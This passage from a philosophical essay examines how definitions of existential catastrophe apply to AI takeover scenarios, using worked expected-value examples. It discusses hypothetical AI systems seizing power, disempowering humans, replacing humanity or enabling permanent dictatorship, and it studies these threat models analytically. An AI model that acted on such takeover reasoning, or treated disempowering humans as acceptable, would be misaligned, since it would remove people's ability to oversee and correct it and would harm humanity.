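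The alternative is to consider the value of humanity's future from each later date onwards, and to require that a large fraction is missing at every date. This excludes the sadist, since the future from 2200 onwards is intact. Greaves does not specify which evidence to use for the later dates, and that choice determines whether the definition remains ex ante. If the evaluator updates the evidence as time passes, the future looks fine once the dictatorship has fallen, so the loss again turns out not to have been permanent. If the evaluator keeps the probabilities from the time of the original assessment, the future from 2100 onwards is worth about 99% less with the takeover than without it, and so is the future from 2500 onwards. The takeover was then an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone escapes.

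Keeping the original probabilities also distinguishes a regime with a 1% chance of *ever* falling from one with a 1% chance of falling *each year*. The first removes 99% of expected value at every later date. The second has only a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years. If humanity would recover fully and could survive for millions of years, the second regime would do terrible harm while it lasted but would not be an existential catastrophe.

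### How much must be lost

Ord leaves the threshold vague, but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The two halves of this phrase are different tests, since an event that leaves 40% of our potential has removed the greater part, but 40% is more than "very little". Greaves's suggestions of 50% and 90% correspond roughly to these two tests. Whatever the threshold, several smaller losses can together exceed it without any one of them reaching it. Two events that each remove 40% of the remaining value together remove 64%, but neither is an existential catastrophe even if the threshold is 50%.

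Leaving out smaller losses does little harm if "existential catastrophe" is only a label, but it matters more if people use the category to set priorities, as Bostrom does with a rule he calls Maxipok. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom recommends it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity.

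MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that Maxipok can lead people to neglect better ways of improving the future, or even to make it worse. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which one simply wastes the time or money available. With an existential catastrophe valued at zero, the expected gain from x is:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Pₓ and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under each option, and Kₓ and K_b are the expected values of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

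In their example, Strong World Government, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. Forming a world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government makes the future 4 units worse in expectation, yet someone following Maxipok would form it.

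Such cases would hardly matter if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone does. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom defended a similar view in an earlier exchange, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it.

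MacAskill and Assadi also consider whether the best uses of resources might be so much better than the others that any future without them is nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this, but argue that even if it is true, Dichotomy could fail because different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that use resources in the best way control 30% of them, the future could be worth about 30% of the maximum, and early decisions about who may settle where could raise or lower that share. Such decisions matter only if their effects last. MacAskill and Assadi think they could, because artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely and settlers might be able to defend distant star systems even against much stronger attackers.

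In online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other rules people might follow. The same commenter proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which *most* lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value the future would otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes even with α at 90%, so preventing existential catastrophe would include preventing them. This is a good reply to the charge that Maxipok ignores lock-in, but nobody knows whether most bad lock-ins are that bad. It also does not help with Strong World Government, where the lock-in loses only 5% of the value.

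All of this is compatible with Greaves's definition, which doesn't imply that only existential catastrophes matter. For setting priorities, MacAskill and Assadi prefer the broader category of "grand challenges", which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A grand challenge is a development where decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates to produce the best result. Like Greaves, MacAskill and Moorhouse use evidential probabilities, so a stable global dictatorship qualifies even if a successful revolution remains possible. A technology that might let a regime permanently seize 1% of all resources can also qualify.

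Greaves's inequality has trouble when the expected future is bad or only slightly better than extinction. Measuring against an ideal civilisation avoids this, because the ideal is always far better than extinction. But this measure would not work with her thresholds. If the ideal is worth 100, the expected future 8 and extinction 0, extinction destroys only 8% of the difference between the ideal and extinction, so with α at 50% even extinction would not be an existential catastrophe.

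## Which AI takeovers count under each definition

Writers use "AI takeover" for several different things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the term for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. This excludes cases in which a group of people seizes power with the help of AI, or in which AI makes the world too complex for humans to steer.

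Bales describes three ways humans could lose power. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, roughly the power to make them do what they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, perhaps because AI systems have taken the resources they need for food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

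Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People on Earth might live well, but they would have no say in most of what happens. Even AI systems that did not care about humans might accept this arrangement if people had weapons destructive enough to make seizing the Earth too risky.

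Bales mostly sets aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, so a further premise is needed to conclude that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith supplies one in an argument about power-seeking AI before 2070. The last of its six premises is that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 95% if the other five are true, but admits to not having thought about it very much. Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about the technology but gave the last premise 50% would put the existential risk at 2.7%, about half of the original 5%.

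The premise covers only unintended disempowerment because Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may be right if people choose it with full knowledge. Under Greaves's definitions, choice matters only through its effect on value. A deliberate handover might go better than an accidental one, or choosing might itself have value. But a handover that everyone voted for would still be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed enough of the future's value.

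### Six scenarios

The table shows which of six scenarios count as existential catastrophes under four definitions: premature extinction (Definition 1.2), loss of actual value (3.1), loss of expected value with imaging (4.3), and loss of the best future that remains possible. A dagger marks verdicts that Greaves gives or that carry over directly from her cases. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions.

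| Scenario | Premature extinction | Actual value | Expected value with imaging | Best possible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sentient AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Yes† | Yes | Yes† | No, read literally† |
| AI with uncertain values replaces humans | Not if the AI is intelligent and sentient† | Only if the AI's future is bad enough | At α = 50% but not at 90%, in the example below | No |
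| Humans live comfortably but without power | No | Depends mainly on what the AI does elsewhere | Depends mainly on what the AI is likely to do elsewhere | No |
| A human group rules permanently through AI | No† | Yes, if the regime is grim and lasts† | Yes, if the regime is grim and very likely to last† | No† |
| Humans gradually lose influence | No | Yes, if the process is one event and the loss is large enough | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
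| Civilisation stagnates permanently | No | No, unless some event causes it | No, unless some event causes it† | No |

The last column has the same answer throughout because hardly anything makes a good future strictly impossible. Carlsmith compares an AI that has taken over to a person standing at a window. The AI could still choose to create an excellent future, just as the person could choose to jump, but we can't infer from this whether either will do so.

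### How much value AI successors might create

For the second scenario, suppose that the expected value of the future is 80 before AI systems replace humans. The AI systems have a 30% chance of creating a future worth 100 and a 70% chance of creating one worth 0, so the expected value falls to 30. The loss is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, which makes the replacement an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

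With these values, the replacement counts at the 50% threshold if the chance of a good AI future is below 40%, and at the 90% threshold only if that chance is below 8%. Calling replacement by unaligned AI an existential catastrophe in the stricter sense therefore requires being quite confident that the AI future would not be good.

One reason for optimism Carlsmith considers is that all sufficiently intelligent systems might converge on the same goals because those goals are right. He thinks this is a bad reason. If programmers build an AI to lose at chess, greater intelligence will make it better at losing. It won't start trying to win just because winning is the point of the game, and it won't turn to relieving poverty even if it understands what people mean by "good".

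Convergence might also come from the advantages of cooperation, since agents that treat others well can often expect good treatment in return. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but notes that intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities. The incentive to cooperate also depends on relative power, so relying on it would be unwise when AI systems are much more powerful than humans.

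A future run by AI systems could also be good without moral convergence. The systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, they might get what they want, or their goals might partly overlap with human ones. These possibilities deserve more weight than moral convergence, because AI systems could create welfare without aiming at it. But welfare created as a by-product would probably fall far short of what the same resources could produce if they were used for that purpose. The systems might also have no experiences at all, which would result in what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a rich civilisation with nobody there to benefit from it.

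They might even suffer. If we keep the 30% chance of a future worth 100 but add a 10% chance of one worth −100, the expected value after the replacement is 20, and the loss rises to 75%.

Nobody has good evidence for any of these probabilities. If Carlsmith's remaining 5% is the chance that the AI future is worth 100, and it is otherwise worth 0, the replacement reduces expected value from 80 to 5. This 94% loss meets either threshold. Someone who puts that chance at 30% would deny that the same event is an existential catastrophe at the 90% threshold. The two would disagree less sharply under the actual-value definition, since both would say that the replacement is probably a catastrophe, one with 95% confidence and the other with 70%.

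### Comfortable but powerless

Whether a takeover that leaves humans comfortable is an existential catastrophe depends little on their comfort. Suppose that without the takeover people would have settled much of the galaxy, and that only 1 of the future's 80 units of value would have come from Earth. If the AI leaves the Earth to humans and makes nothing of value elsewhere, the takeover destroys 79 units, or nearly 99% of the future's value. If the AI fills the rest of the galaxy with flourishing minds, the takeover may destroy nothing. If humans would never have left the Earth, the takeover might strip them of all their power but reduce future welfare very little.

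Many people will feel that this leaves out what is wrong with powerlessness. Greaves allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could also be an existential catastrophe, so one could count human self-government as valuable too. In this example, losing self-government would pass even the lower threshold on its own only if self-government accounted for more than 40 of the 80 units. Someone who thinks it matters, but less than that, should call the takeover a grave wrong but not an existential catastrophe.

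Bales raises the related question of whether morality is "insatiable", requiring people to devote vast resources to moral ends if they can. If it is, a flourishing Earth is much less valuable than a flourishing galaxy. But if a single flourishing civilisation achieves most of what matters, humans who keep the Earth keep most of the value.

### Human rulers with obedient AI

A dictatorship that rules through AI is not an AI takeover in Bales's sense. It also does not disenfranchise humanity as a species, since a human still shapes civilisation. It falls outside Carlsmith's premise too, which is about systems that nobody controls disempowering nearly all humans. Greaves does not need these boundaries, and most of her cases of disempowerment are dictatorships.

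The difference matters because measures against one danger can increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. Such an AI may seize power for itself if its goals differ from those its designers intended, but if it reliably does what its controllers want, they may use it to subjugate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make such misuse easier, though they think some approaches could avoid this.

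Suppose a new technique makes an AI takeover five percentage points less likely and a permanent dictatorship five points more likely, and that either would leave the future with no value. Existential risk on Greaves's definition would be unchanged, although someone who tracks only AI takeover would report a large improvement. The two outcomes need not be equally bad. A ruler with decent aims might preserve much of the future's value, and so might an AI whose goals are only slightly wrong.

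### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose power even if no AI system tries to take it. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because they depend on people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and they spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police officers who are willing to obey. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't. Elections might continue while governments funded by taxes on AI companies have less and less reason to listen to voters, much as governments with large oil revenues can ignore their citizens.

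Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They regard even the relative kind as an enormous loss of human potential and call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. Under Greaves's definition, the relative kind raises the same questions as a sudden takeover that leaves people comfortable. Gradual disempowerment is also harder to classify because an existential catastrophe has to be an event.

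Suppose humans lose influence in steps, each of which removes 20% of the remaining expected value. No single step reaches either threshold, but four steps together remove 59%, and eleven remove 91%.

This can happen only if people still have a real chance of stopping at every step. Expected value already reflects what is likely to come next, so if the evidence showed that the first step made all the others inevitable, that step alone would reduce it by 91%. A decision to let AI run the economy could then be an existential catastrophe even if daily life hardly changed for decades.

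If no step is decisive, the remaining option is to treat the whole process as one event. Greaves's examples support this. She treats the COVID-19 pandemic as an event, although it lasted for years, and her catastrophes short of extinction include extreme climate change, which builds up through many separate acts. On this reading, imaging on "humans lose nearly all their influence over the coming century" gives a loss of 91%. Ord more narrowly understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*).

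Kasirzadeh thinks this picture of a decisive moment has led people to neglect another kind of danger. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fabricated media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

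Here the final shock can count as an existential catastrophe even if most of the damage came earlier. Suppose years of erosion reduce expected value from 80 to 20 by making collapse likely, and a modest shock then reduces it to 0. The shock counts at any threshold because it removes all the remaining value. The erosion removed three times as much, but it counts only if it is treated as a single event, and then only at the 50% threshold. For preventing such a collapse, the erosion matters more than the shock.

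### Stagnation as a non-event

Stagnation is harder to classify than gradual disempowerment because it may not involve any process. Greaves thinks it natural to call the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, and humanity's failure ever to found one a non-event. On this view, the failure to settle space is not an existential catastrophe, however much value is lost. She adds that an event that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe.

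In two hypothetical futures, humans stay on Earth forever and lose 95% of the value they could otherwise have expected. In one, an AI system takes power and permanently bans space travel. In the other, people never get round to leaving. If an existential catastrophe has to be an event, only the first future contains one, although the second is just as bad. Greaves calls this restriction natural but not obligatory, and anyone estimating the probability of a wasted future has good reason to drop it. The restriction does less harm when the aim is to find disasters to prevent, because people could try to stop the ban.

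### When people already expect a takeover

Under the expected-value definition, a bad outcome that is already almost certain may not count as an existential catastrophe, because its occurrence hardly reduces expected value. Greaves makes this point with an abstract proposition, but it also applies to an AI takeover that was almost certain beforehand.

Suppose the future is worth 4 if there is a takeover and 100 if there is not. If the probability of a takeover is 50%, the expected value is 52, and a takeover removes 48 of it, or 92%. If the probability is 95%, the expected value is 8.8, and a takeover removes 4.8 of it, or 55%. A takeover stops counting at the 90% threshold once its probability exceeds 62.5%, and at the 50% threshold once its probability exceeds about 96%.

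Existential risk can therefore fall even as evidence mounts that a takeover is coming. At the 90% threshold, the risk rises to 62.5% and then drops to zero, because the takeover no longer counts as an existential catastrophe.

One can reply that the catastrophe happened earlier. If a company's release of a new system raised the probability of takeover from 50% to 95%, the release reduced expected value by 83%, from 52 to 8.8. At the 50% threshold, the release was itself an existential catastrophe. This verdict is sensible, but it requires an earlier event that greatly reduced expected value. There may be no such event if a takeover was very likely from the moment anyone first considered the matter.

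A takeover should not count for less because people saw it coming, since it still leaves the future worth 4 when it could have been worth 100. One remedy is to compare the expected value given a takeover with the expected value given no takeover, which makes the loss 96% however likely the takeover was. If several companies are close to building the same dangerous system, another takeover would probably have happened without this one, so the event has to be "some AI system takes over" rather than "this AI system takes over".

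If people go by expected value, none of this changes how hard they should try to prevent a takeover. Lowering a takeover's probability by one percentage point adds 0.96 units of expected value, whether that probability starts at 50% or 95%.

### Separate endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid this problem by defining existential catastrophe through outcomes. They treat it as a family of three endpoints:

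- human extinction
- the irreversible collapse of civilisation
- the permanent loss of meaningful human influence.

They distinguish an endpoint from the probability of reaching it. A society with a 1% chance of recovery has not yet collapsed irreversibly, and if it recovers, it never reached the endpoint. Their approach resembles Greaves's actual-value definition in this respect. A takeover counts even if everyone expected it, and gradual disempowerment can count without anyone deciding where one event ends and the next begins.

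The endpoints can overlap, so adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of reaching at least one. If extinction has a probability of 4% and permanent loss of influence has a probability of 6%, but every extinction also involves that loss, the chance of at least one is 6%, not 10%.

Greaves also discusses replacing evaluative terms with descriptive ones more generally. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible advantage is that it would suit scientific settings that discourage talk of value. She doubts that this justifies such a definition, but accepts that descriptive terms can focus attention on the cases that matter most. The drawback is that a list drawn up this way reflects its makers' beliefs about which outcomes are bad.

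Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would end humanity's prospects, and they acknowledge that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects on would have to revise the classification. They count comfortable powerlessness if it is permanent and sufficiently curtails humanity's potential, so one still has to judge how much value has been lost. A prosperous civilisation that never leaves the Earth might reach none of their three endpoints. Dictatorship is also hard to classify, because they leave open how influence must be shared among people, and a handful of rulers with obedient AI would still have plenty of it.
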